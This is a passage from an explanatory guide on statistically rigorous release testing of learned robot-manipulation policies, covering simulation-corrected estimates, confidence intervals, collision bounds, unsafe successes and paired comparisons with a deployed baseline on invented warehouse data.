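In the invented example, the testers try this for dim light with a full tote. Like Badithela and colleagues, they give partial credit. A success earns one point, and a trial that fails after the arm has lifted an item out of the tote earns half a point. In 50 real trials, the candidate succeeds 32 times and earns half a point 14 times, for a mean score of 0.78. Its mean score is 0.90 on simulated copies of the same 50 layouts and 0.92 on 1,000 other simulated scenes.

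0.92 + (0.78 − 0.90) = 0.80

Simulated scores are 0.12 too high in this condition, and the correction subtracts that amount. If the record gave only the simulated score, its interval would be roughly 0.91 to 0.93, which excludes both the real result and the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate of 0.80 includes half-finished picks, so the testers can't compare it with the required 0.75, which applies to full successes. The candidate still has only 32 full successes in 50, so it misses the requirement. A company that wants to use combined estimates to pass a release should say so before testing and use the same scoring rule throughout.

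The correction makes the average right, but it doesn't always narrow the interval. With very many simulated runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the differences between real and simulated results vary across the paired scenes. The simulator narrows the interval only if these differences vary less than the real results themselves, and if they vary more, the testers would have done better to leave it out. When real and simulated results are equally spread out, the simulator helps only if the correlation between them is above 0.5.

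In the invented example, the candidate's 50 real scores have a variance of about 0.10, which gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.87 by an ordinary approximation. If the differences have a variance of 0.06, the combined interval is 0.73 to 0.87, which is moderately narrower. If their variance is 0.12, the combined interval is 0.70 to 0.90, which is wider than the interval from the real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of savings, getting the same precision from real tests alone would have taken over a quarter more effort. The differences between paired real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.054, against 0.104 for the real scores.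 Each real score was an average of five runs, so the 60 pairs required 300 runs on the robot.

With π0, a more general policy, SureSim saved over 20% of the real trials when the starting positions included a difficult one. When the researchers used only the three easier positions, π0's average real score was 0.98 and the correlation with simulation was −0.05. The variance of the differences was 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores, and none of their methods beat the real trials alone. This is a problem for release decisions, because a policy that is ready for release should also have very few failures, which leaves little variation for the simulator to predict.

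Extra simulation also stops helping beyond a certain amount. In a check that reused simulated objects up to 50,000 times, the interval stopped shrinking within about 5,000, and the 60 real pairs determined its remaining width.

Matching simulated runs closely to real ones improves the result. The researchers used the same random seed on the robot and in the simulator. They averaged 20 simulated runs, moving the object within a 2 cm square, because a tiny difference in position can change the outcome of a single run. They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. A sign-off record should include any such tuning, which the testers should finish before they run the paired trials.

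The method's guarantee assumes that the paired scenes and the extra scenes are random samples of the same conditions. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this assumption, because their real objects came from a collection of about 120 and most of the simulated ones came from an online library. In the harder π0 test, the policy's simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. Under the formula, that difference lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are harder than the ones the robot will handle, the lower estimate is wrong. The invented company can avoid this problem by drawing all its layouts from the same order log. A correction measured in dim light with a full tote is also not evidence of how the robot will perform in bright light or with glass.

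### When a simulator reports zero

ROBOGATE, the tool used for Kim's 20,000 runs with a scripted controller, is also meant as a release test. A policy passes only if it meets all five limits.

| Measure in ROBOGATE | Limit |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per attempt | At most 1.1 times the baseline's |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline's rate |

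As under Yang and colleagues' rule, a policy can't make up for a collision by being fast. But the limits apply to observed rates, so a policy that succeeded in 63 of the tool's 68 scenes would pass, although its true success rate could be as low as 84%. The limit on missed grasps also depends on the baseline. Kim's scripted baseline never missed, so a new policy measured against it would fail after a single miss.

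Kim also combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100, which is much less useful. GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA VLA that Kim had retrained, scored 49 without succeeding once. It got 25 points for avoiding collisions and more for speed, since its attempts lasted 2.2 seconds on average. A missed grasp ends the attempt, so a policy could get these points by quickly closing its gripper on air. The published formula can't produce the 49, because its weights allow at most 45 points for a policy with no successes. Kim also reports 8 collisions for one model in the main results but 14 in the appendix, and some average times exceed 60 seconds although attempts are supposed to stop after 15. A sign-off record should report the separate measures and leave out the score.

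Kim's main finding is that the same retrained weights succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO and in none of the 68 ROBOGATE scenes, which run in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Six other VLAs, including the original GR00T N1.6, also scored zero. The scripted controller solved all 68 scenes, so Kim rules out a fault in the test software. Kim concludes that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industry.

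That check is too weak because a scripted controller can calculate its movements from the positions of the objects. Its success shows that the arm can reach them and that the scoring works, but not that a VLA receives the right pictures or that the software converts its outputs correctly. Choi and colleagues found that one such error, confusing absolute positions with relative movements, was enough to produce a score of 0%. GR00T N1.6 itself scored 0% in another simulator that didn't supply the gripper's position, and 59.7% once they added the missing input.

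Several details of Kim's set-up could cause a similar problem. According to RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, a policy for LIBERO receives images from two cameras and eight numbers describing the robot's state, and outputs movements on a scale from −1 to 1. Kim describes a single camera that captures the screen, although the retrained model expects a front view and a wrist view. The scale of the movements may also be wrong. In an example configuration from robosuite, the software on which LIBERO runs, a full-scale output moves the gripper 5 cm or turns it 0.5 radians. ROBOGATE uses 2 cm and 0.05 radians. If it passes the model's outputs through unchanged, each step covers 40% of the intended distance and 10% of the intended rotation. The gripper might then close before it reaches the object, which would be consistent with the retrained model's 68 failures, all of which were missed grasps.

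None of this proves a mismatch. LIBERO's own settings could differ from the robosuite example, and Isaac Sim does have different graphics, physics and objects. These differences can badly hurt a policy's performance, though in Wang and colleagues' tests the three protocol-faithful models still succeeded in 45% to 71% of runs after a change of camera view. Kim's experiment doesn't rule out an interface fault, which could explain the zeros. Someone could test for one by taking the movements from a successful LIBERO run, replaying them in Isaac Sim and checking whether the gripper follows the same path.

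Even if the gap between two simulators were genuine, a buyer couldn't use it to work out how the policy performs on a real arm. Kim has no results from real robots yet and plans 500 real trials. Kim also works for AgentAI, the company that offers the tool, and so has an interest in showing that benchmarks aren't enough. *AgentAI's Robot Safety Verification Platform 'RoboGate' Selected for Nvidia Inception*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives a later, company-reported pass rate of 16.2% for GR00T models over 240 scenarios. The software is open source, so others can check the results.

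The invented company can guard against this kind of error by running its baseline in the simulator before it runs the candidate. The baseline succeeds in 86% to 88% of real trials in each condition, so if it scores close to zero in the simulator, the testers should look for a fault in the wrapper before they draw any conclusion about the candidate.

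## Run and report real trials for each condition

Testers can use simulation to choose which conditions to test, but the invented site's pass criteria apply to the real robot. The candidate described so far missed them, succeeding in 32 of 50 trials in dim light with a full tote. Its developer therefore collects more demonstrations in that condition and retrains the policy. The retrained policy is a new release and needs its own trials. From here on, "the candidate" means this retrained policy.

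The testers also draw new layouts, because the developer watched recordings of the failed trials to decide what to demonstrate. A good score on the old layouts might only show that the policy had learned those layouts. The first candidate's results stay in the record.

### How to run the trials

Most of the procedure comes from robot-learning research. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, most of whom work at the Toyota Research Institute, recommended it for comparing learned policies. A larger team at the institute then applied it on an unusual scale. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations with policies trained on a single task, using 1,800 real trials, 50 for each policy, task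 and condition.

The testers first draw the starting layouts. In the invented example, they pick 50 entries from the warehouse's order log for each condition and put those items in a tote. The draw has to be random because the layout can determine whether a policy succeeds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting layouts, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who happened to give one policy more of the easy layouts would have made it look much better.

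The layouts also have to be as hard as the ones in real use. Barreiros and colleagues made their tasks hard enough to aim for about 50% success, where differences between policies are easiest to see. They also avoided kinds of change that would have made many trials fail. Both choices suit a study of training methods but are unsuitable for a sign-off record, because the site needs to know how often the robot will fail with the site's own totes.

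Before each trial, a tester rebuilds the layout from a reference picture. In the Toyota study, a screen overlaid the reference picture on the live camera image, and the tester moved the objects until the two matched. Matching the layouts also helps testers notice other changes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated some of the shirt trials from the same layouts after a reorganisation of their lab. A policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials failed in all 8 repeats. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Since the shirts started in the same positions, the researchers suspected that something else in the surroundings had changed.

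A photo from above records only the top layer of a full tote. The testers in this invented example therefore load the items in a recorded order and photograph each layer, although they will never reproduce the lower layers exactly.

The testers then run both the candidate and the baseline from that layout, in random order, before moving on to the next. If the light fades or the gripper pads wear down, both versions are affected about equally. Software chooses the order and hides it from the tester so that she can't favour one version. She may still recognise a version by the way it moves. One simple check, proposed here and not part of either study, is to have her guess the version after each trial. If she is right far more than half the time, the testers should record that the blinding failed.

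Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criteria and someone else score the trials, which exposes gaps in the wording. They advise against having people who recorded demonstrations run the tests, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

The tester scores each trial with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions, because observers can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three researchers who watched, two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. For the packing robot, the questions include "Did the gripper lift an item?", "Does the item lie wholly inside the tray?" and "Did the arm touch anything except the items, the tote and the tray?"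 The answers also show where a policy fails. In one test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4, usually because it couldn't pick the pancake up again.

The 30-second limit in the scoring rule matters too. In the Toyota study, policies did better at a mug-turning task on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, but a tester decided when to stop the real ones. When the team cut the real trials off at the simulator's limit, the success rate was similarly low to that in simulation.

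Finally, someone else checks a share of the scores. Barreiros and colleagues had separate reviewers check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, which included earlier rounds. The reviewers disagreed with the original scores on success in 2.31% of cases and on the rubric questions in 6.25%. The team also compared each recorded success with its rubric answers and corrected five trials.

An error rate of 2% is about one trial in 50, and a single error can change whether a condition reaches the pass mark of 44 successes. The invented company therefore decides in advance to review a random quarter of all trials, plus every trial in any condition that ends within two successes of the pass mark. It doesn't let the developer choose which trials to review, because reviewing only the failures can add successes but never remove any.

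### Turning counts into intervals

The Wilson interval, which the invented company chose before testing, uses only the observed success rate p, the number of trials n, and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

**Interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

For 39 successes in 50 trials, p is 0.78. The numerator is 0.818 ± 0.121 and the denominator is 1.077, which gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.87.

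The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when the success rate is near 100%. For 49 successes in 50 trials, it gives an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible. For 50 in 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the robot is certain to succeed every time.

| Condition (invented data) | Candidate successes | 95% Wilson interval | Lower end at least 0.75? | Collisions |
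|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard light, sparse tote | 49 of 50 | 0.90 to 1.00 | Yes | 0 |
| Standard light, full tote | 48 of 50 | 0.87 to 0.99 | Yes | 0 |
| Dim light, sparse tote | 47 of 50 | 0.84 to 0.98 | Yes | 0 |
| Dim light, full tote | 39 of 50 | 0.65 to 0.87 | No | 0 |

Retraining helped in dim light with a full tote, but the candidate is still five successes short of passing. Its true success rate may be above 75%, but these trials don't show it. If the observed rate stayed at 78%, it would take about 800 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 75%. The testers also can't keep adding trials until the result looks better, because repeatedly checking for a pass makes it more likely that the candidate will pass by chance.

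The exact (Clopper-Pearson) and Wilson intervals are also common. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval does so only on average and can fall somewhat short for particular rates. The exact interval is usually wider. For 39 successes in 50 trials, it runs from 0.64 to 0.88.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which success rates were plausible before the trials and updates it with the results. Barreiros and colleagues assumed every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and they plotted the whole updated distribution instead of just the ends of the interval. For the candidate's 39 successes, this method gives 0.65 to 0.87, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimals. The starting assumption still has some effect. One single-task policy in the Toyota study never set a breakfast table successfully,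 yet its plotted average was slightly above zero. After 50 failures in 50 trials, this method gives an average of about 2%.

The candidate fails in dim light with a full tote under all three methods.

### What zero collisions can show

The candidate didn't collide with anything in 200 trials. To see what this rules out, suppose that it collides in a fraction r of its picks. The chance of seeing no collisions in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate for which this chance is still 5% is

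**r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 200 trials, r is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At 1,000 picks a day, a policy with this rate would have about 15 collisions a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 200 trials are too few to show that.

This bound also assumes that the trials have the same mix of conditions as picks in use. Each condition had only 50 trials, so the bound for a single condition is 5.8%. If collisions happened only in dim light with a full tote, which makes up 20% of picks, the candidate could have up to about 12 collisions a day.

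The same formula shows how many trials a developer needs for a high success rate if none of them fails.

| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| At least 95% success | 59 |
| At least 99% success | 299 |
| At least 99.9% success | 2,995 |

One failure raises the first figure from 59 to 93. The last row also applies to collisions. The testers would need 2,995 collision-free trials to show that the robot has at most one collision per 1,000 picks, about 15 times as many trials as they ran. For a rare and serious event, the evidence has to come mainly from safeguards that don't depend on the policy, such as the scanner that stops the arm when someone enters the marked area.

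### Successes that are unsafe

*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for a run in which the robot completes its task but does something dangerous. In one of the paper's simulated scenes, a bottle rests on a coffee can that the robot has to move onto a plate. The bottle falls when the policy picks up the can, but the can reaches the plate, so an ordinary scoring rule records a success.

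They built 97 tasks of this sort. In 27 tasks, the danger is already there at the start, as with the bottle. In 40, it arises during the movement, for example when the arm carries a dumbbell over a pair of glasses. In the other 30, the robot can leave something unstable behind, so the simulation continues for five seconds after the task is complete to show whether anything slides or falls. Every task has a safe solution.

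With ordinary instructions, the four policies tested completed the task in 33.74% of runs, but only 9.84% of runs were both successful and safe, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. When the instruction also described the specific hazard, overall success fell to 22.02% and safe success to 5.91%.

These figures show that a scorer who looks only at the end result can miss most of the dangerous behaviour. People who watched 240 of the recordings mostly agreed with the automatic safety labels, so a fault in the scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. The figures don't predict how often a packing robot will do damage, because all the runs took place in simulation and every task gave the policy an easy but unsafe shortcut.

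A low violation rate can mislead as well. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest rate in the tasks about unstable endings, at 39.33%, but it completed only 10.62% of all tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may rarely have got far enough to put anything down. Across all tasks, about 79% of its successes were unsafe, the highest share of the four policies.

The invented record therefore has a separate column for each of these outcomes.

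| Column | What the tester enters | What the success rate alone would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the trial met the scoring rule | |
| Safety violation | Contact with anything except the items, tote and tray, or an item landing off the bench | The arm hits a lamp and then fills the tray correctly |
| Intervention | Who stopped or helped the robot, and why | The tester stops the arm just before it hits the lamp |
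| Near miss | The gripper passes within 20 mm of a fixture without touching it | The arm fills the tray after almost hitting the lamp |

Without the intervention column, nobody can interpret the zero in the collision column. An attentive tester who stops the arm whenever it heads for the lamp will record no collisions, but nobody will be there to stop it on the night shift. If the testers had stopped the arm three times for this reason, a cautious reader would count those stops as collisions, which would raise the bound from 1.5% to nearly 4%.

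Near misses happen more often than collisions, so 200 trials may be enough to show that one version has more near misses than another. The testers can use the arm's recorded joint positions to calculate the distances. They shouldn't convert the near-miss count into a collision rate, because nobody knows how many near misses occur per collision.

The scoring rule has to specify how these events affect success. In a sample report, Kress-Gazit and colleagues count a trial as successful if an energy bar ends up on a tray, even if the robot hits other objects. This is acceptable because they state it explicitly; otherwise, many readers would assume that a successful trial had no collisions.

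### What the intervals leave out

An interval accounts only for chance variation in the trial results. It assumes that the testers picked one policy in advance and that the trials were independent and typical of real use. Several common practices break these assumptions without changing the calculated interval.

#### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run usually produces several checkpoints, and developers want to release the best one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SuperSuit*, tested three checkpoints of each policy on a mobile two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task, and reported the best of the three. They state that their Wilson intervals don't account for this selection. If all three checkpoints had a true success rate of 80%, the best would score about 87% on average, purely by luck.

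A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with one set of trials and measuring its success rate with another. The same problem arises more slowly when a company tests one candidate after another. A version with a true success rate of 75% has about a 2% chance of reaching 44 successes in 50 trials. If the developer retrains it five times without improving it and tests each result, the chance that at least one reaches 44 is about 9%. The record should therefore list every candidate the company tested for this release, including the one with 32 successes.

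Random variation in training matters less for a release than for research. Barreiros and colleagues name it as a limitation because they wanted to compare training methods and had trained each policy only once. A company releases one particular checkpoint, so it doesn't matter whether another training run would have turned out worse. The Toyota team discovered after its trials that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have been too expensive, so the team checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment. In a sign-off, the real-trial results would still hold for the flawed checkpoint but not for a corrected one.

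#### Testing a single robot

If the testers run all 200 trials on one arm, the intervals apply only to that arm, because even arms of the same model differ. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a better design. The researchers trained policies with data from up to 96 robots, then tested them on two other robots of the same model, with 60 trials on each. On a phone-packaging task, the policy trained with data from all 96 succeeded in 98.3% of the 120 trials, which gives an interval of about 94% to 99.5%.

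They also found that on three of the five tasks, adding human corrections collected on a single robot could leave the policy worse on the two test robots than before. They suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

Testing on two robots is much better than testing on one, but two is still a small sample. If one arm in a fleet of ten has a fault that upsets the policy, a test on two randomly chosen arms will miss it 80% of the time, however many trials each arm runs. The invented company could split each condition's 50 layouts between two or more arms that supplied no training data, and run a short check on every other arm before it starts work.

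#### Counting repeated trials as independent

Fifty trials on 50 different layouts give more information than five trials on each of ten layouts. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test, the layout largely determined the outcome, so repeating it added little. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per layout and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same layout. With five trials per layout and a correlation of 0.5, 50 trials give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

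Trials can also depend on each other because they share a day, a calibration or a tester. Spreading them over several days helps and gives testers some chance of noticing drift.

#### Testing many conditions

If each of four intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, the chance that at least one misses is about 19%. The invented site's rule partly guards against this because every condition has to pass, so one lucky result can't get a release approved everywhere. The danger is greater if the company tests many conditions and approves the robot for whichever pass. Suppose there are 40 conditions and the true rate is exactly 75% in all of them. The chance that at least one reaches 44 successes is about 54%, and the company would then approve the robot for a condition where it had only been lucky. To reduce this risk, the company can require a higher level of confidence in each condition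 or repeat the trials in the conditions it wants to approve.

### The cost in robot time

Developers can fairly object that this testing takes too long. Running 200 two-minute trials for each of two versions takes more than 13 hours of robot time, while retraining a policy may take only a few hours. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that matching the reference pictures slowed each trial.

Many researchers run fewer trials. Chen and colleagues ran 20 per task for each checkpoint. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 per task and method in tests with transparent and reflective objects. But small tests have their own drawback, which falls mostly on the developer under the invented site's rule. The table shows how a policy with a true success rate of 94% in every condition would fare.

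| Trials per condition | Successes needed | Chance of passing one condition | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 48% | 5% |
| 30 | 28 | 73% | 29% |
| 50 | 44 | 97% | 89% |

With 12 trials per condition, the company would nearly always send a good policy back for retraining. Lowering the threshold would reduce this but let more bad policies pass. Barreiros and colleagues found that many of the differences they measured showed up only with more trials than usual, and they warn that many robotics papers may be reporting noise.

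Testers can save time by using simulation to reject a clearly worse version before running real trials. They can also stop testing a condition at the seventh failure, since 44 successes in 50 are then out of reach. For a policy that fails 22% of the time, the seventh failure comes after about 32 trials on average. Testers have to write this rule down beforehand and report the condition as stopped early, because stopping this way biases the measured success rate downwards. They also lose some of the trials they would need to compare the two versions.

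If running 50 trials in dim light with a full tote is still too expensive, the company can remove that condition from the ODD and not operate the robot under it.

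## Compare the candidate with the deployed policy

A candidate that meets the pass criteria is good enough for the site, but it may not be an improvement. It could clear the 0.75 threshold in some condition and still do worse there than the deployed policy, whose weaknesses the packers already know and work around. The testers therefore compare the two policies in every condition.

### Why the baseline has to run again

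The invented company already has results for its baseline, which succeeded in 174 of 200 trials in the first round. Reusing them would halve the robot time, but the company would have to assume that nothing else had changed since then.

Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, tested that assumption at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, with the same model and software throughout. The engineers compared the success rate in earlier weeks with that of the last two weeks. Since nobody had deliberately changed anything, nearly all the 95% intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. A team that had tried a new model every two weeks would have picked the one from weeks 13 and 14 as the best and the one from weeks 9 and 10 as the worst, although they were all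 the same model.

More trials wouldn't have solved this, because they would only have measured each fortnight's conditions more precisely. Bose and Kuang list bumps, wear, changing light and battery charge as possible causes. When they shuffled the same trials into random groups, the intervals included zero, as expected, because shuffling spreads the good and bad weeks evenly. For the same reason, they argue for running the baseline and the new version over the same period and choosing at random which one runs next.

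In the invented example, the baseline succeeded in 43 of 50 trials in dim light with a full tote in the first round. In the new round, on new layouts, it succeeded in 46. If the testers had compared the candidate's 39 successes with the baseline's first-round result, they would have seen a gap of four instead of seven.

Bose and Kuang consider the difference from the baseline more informative than the absolute success rate, which depends on the state of the lab that day. A sign-off record needs both, since the packer at the next bench has to deal with every failed pick. The repeated baseline also helps check the absolute rates. If it scores far above or below its success rate in daily use at the site, the trials probably don't represent the site.

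The testers have to compare the candidate with the exact release running at the site, with the same hash and settings, because the developer's copy of "the current version" may have changed since that release was deployed.

### Run both versions on the same layouts

The real trials already follow the procedure this comparison needs. Both versions run from each layout, in random order, and the tester doesn't know which version is running.

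In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare five policies on a real arm. They organised 420 trials into 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout, which the operator restored from reference photographs. Every policy ran three times per block, under an anonymous label and in rotating order. They dropped five further blocks before scoring because nobody could reproduce the layouts reliably, which is much safer than dropping them afterwards.

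Two of the five policies were added after the original sessions and ran on the saved layouts without the other three, except in three final blocks where all five ran together. Comparisons with those two are more exposed to drift. A company may be tempted to reuse the old baseline results in the same way when a new candidate arrives a week after the last comparison. Several candidates can share one baseline, but only if they all run in the same period.

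### Count the layouts where only one version succeeds

A layout that both versions solve, or both fail, doesn't help to decide which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the layouts where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, each such layout would be as likely to favour one as the other.

| Condition (invented data) | Baseline successes | Candidate successes | Only baseline succeeds | Only candidate succeeds | Exact two-sided p |
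|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard light, sparse tote | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Standard light, full tote | 44 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Dim light, sparse tote | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Dim light, full tote | 46 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| All trials | 179 of 200 | 183 of 200 | 12 | 16 | 0.57 |

In dim light with a full tote, the versions disagree on nine layouts, and the baseline wins eight. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the versions were equally good. Nine coin tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes. One has no wins for the candidate and nine have exactly one, so

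**p = 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512 = 0.039**

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two independent groups, ignores the pairing and so discards information. It gives p = 0.09 for 46 successes in 50 against 39 in 50.

The record should print the two counts next to the p-value. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design neutron instruments, does this so that readers can see how few episodes a difference may rest on. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports another useful figure, the share of previously solved cases that fail after a change in the scene. This figure works equally well for a change of policy. In dim light with a full tote, the candidate fails on 8 of the 46 layouts that the baseline solved, or 17%.

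Some of those eight failures may be due to chance, because many policies choose their movements partly at random and can fail on a layout they would solve on the next attempt. To estimate how often results differ by chance alone, the testers can run the baseline twice on a sample of layouts and count how often the two results differ.

#### A better total can hide a worse condition

Like the first candidate, the new one has a regression that doesn't show in the total. It solves four more layouts than the baseline overall but fails more often on full totes in dim light. At 1,000 picks a day, with 200 in that condition, failures there would rise from about 16 to 44 a day.

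The same thing happened on real robots in *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026). Many VLAs produce a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. Using one step makes the policy respond faster without changing its weights, and the researchers tested whether it was enough. They ran six policies on four kitchen tasks in blinded pairs, with 100 trials per task for each setting, or 4,800 in all. With π0.5, the overall success rate barely changed, from 79.0% with ten steps to 78.5% with one. But its success at closing an oven fell from 87% to 74%, a statistically significant drop even after correction for testing four tasks. Its success at opening the oven rose from 63% to 73%, which partly offset that drop in the overall rate.

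#### Failing to prove a regression

In the invented example, the regression in dim light with a full tote has a p-value of 0.039, which is no longer significant after such a correction. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, here four, so each p-value has to be below 0.0125. The Holm correction, which Sujit and colleagues used, applies the same limit to the smallest p-value. With one layout still favouring the candidate, the baseline would have had to win on ten others for the regression to be significant.

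Recording only "no significant regression" would be a serious mistake, because the result is weak evidence of a regression and even weaker evidence against one. The candidate solved seven fewer of the 50 layouts than the baseline did, and an approximate 95% interval, without the correction, puts its true success rate between 3 and 25 percentage points lower.

Researchers correct for multiple comparisons to avoid claiming improvements that don't exist. When a company is testing whether a new release performs worse, the same correction makes real regressions harder to report, and the more conditions the company tests, the harder it gets. That is the wrong trade-off here, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed regression puts a worse policy into use.

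The testers can reasonably treat the result as a suspicion and test it separately. They decide in advance how many new layouts to use, draw them for dim light with a full tote, and run one comparison at the 5% level.

### Stopping early without inflating the error

A fixed test such as McNemar's allows only one look at the results, whereas sequential tests let the testers check after every layout.

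*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP. The testers first choose an acceptable error rate and the largest number of trials they are willing to run. For each number of trials up to that maximum, a program then calculates which pairs of success counts are far enough apart to stop testing. It spreads the permitted error over the whole sequence so that the total stays within the chosen rate.

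| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Trials run per version | Trials STEP needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, earlier and later checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

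Sequential testing saves many trials when one version is clearly worse. For the closer comparisons, the researchers estimate that they would have needed to allow up to 500 trials per version. They warn that an undecided test doesn't mean the policies are equal. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for a test with a fixed number of trials.

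STEP calculates its limits as if the two versions' results were independent, so it gains nothing from shared layouts. It also accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, remove the second restriction with a method called N-SCORE, which accepts partial credit and other scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. To look for a regression, the testers update it after each layout:

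**new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (baseline score − candidate score)]**

The method chooses ξ, a number between 0 and 1, from the earlier results. With a constant ξ of 0.5, a layout that only the baseline solves multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and one that only the candidate solves halves it. If the candidate is no worse, the evidence doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the testers check it. They can therefore stop when the evidence reaches 20 without raising the error rate above 5%.

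In the invented example, eight wins in a row for the baseline would raise the evidence to 25.6 and stop the test. If the candidate's one win came earlier, the evidence would end at 12.8. Correcting for four conditions raises the limit from 20 to 80, and the evidence wouldn't reach 80 in either case.

To measure the savings, the researchers reanalysed trials from the Toyota study described earlier.

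| Trials in total, both policies | Fixed number | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five tasks in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

In one of the real tasks, cutting an apple, 50 trials per policy weren't enough to separate the two policies by success alone, but 29 were enough with partial credit. Partial credit measures something different, though, so a version that lifts more items but places fewer in the tray could score higher and be less useful. Partial credit can give early warning of a regression, but the invented site's criteria still depend on full successes.

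For a sign-off, early stopping mainly saves time on bad candidates. If the evidence for a regression reaches the limit after 20 layouts, the developer can withdraw the candidate. A candidate that is ahead after 20 layouts still has to complete all 50, because the pass rule requires them. Both methods assume the trials are independent draws from the same conditions, so testers can't run the easy layouts first.

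### Show that the candidate is not much worse

In an ordinary test, the testers assume that the two versions are equal and look for evidence against that assumption. A company that runs few trials will rarely find any, and a careless reader will conclude that the candidate is as good as the deployed policy. In a non-inferiority test, the testers instead assume that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to supply enough evidence to reject that assumption.

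Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new product is not unacceptably worse than one already in use, as *On approximate robust confidence distributions* (2022) puts the aim. They first set a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept. If p is the true success rate, the two hypotheses are

**H₀: p(candidate) − p(baseline) ≤ −δ**

**H₁: p(candidate) − p(baseline) > −δ**

The invented site sets δ at 10 percentage points before testing. In dim light with a full tote, that would mean 20 more failed picks a day, which it estimates the packer could still absorb. The testers calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference and check that it lies above −10 points. With n layouts, b solved only by the baseline and c only by the candidate, the difference is d = (c − b)/n, and a simple approximation is

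**lower bound = d − 1.645 × √[ ((b + c)/n − d²) ÷ n ]**

| Condition (invented data) | Difference in points | Lower bound | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard light, sparse tote | +8 | 0 | Yes |
| Standard light, full tote | +8 | 0 | Yes |
| Dim light, sparse tote | +6 | −3 | Yes |
| Dim light, full tote | −14 | −23 | No |

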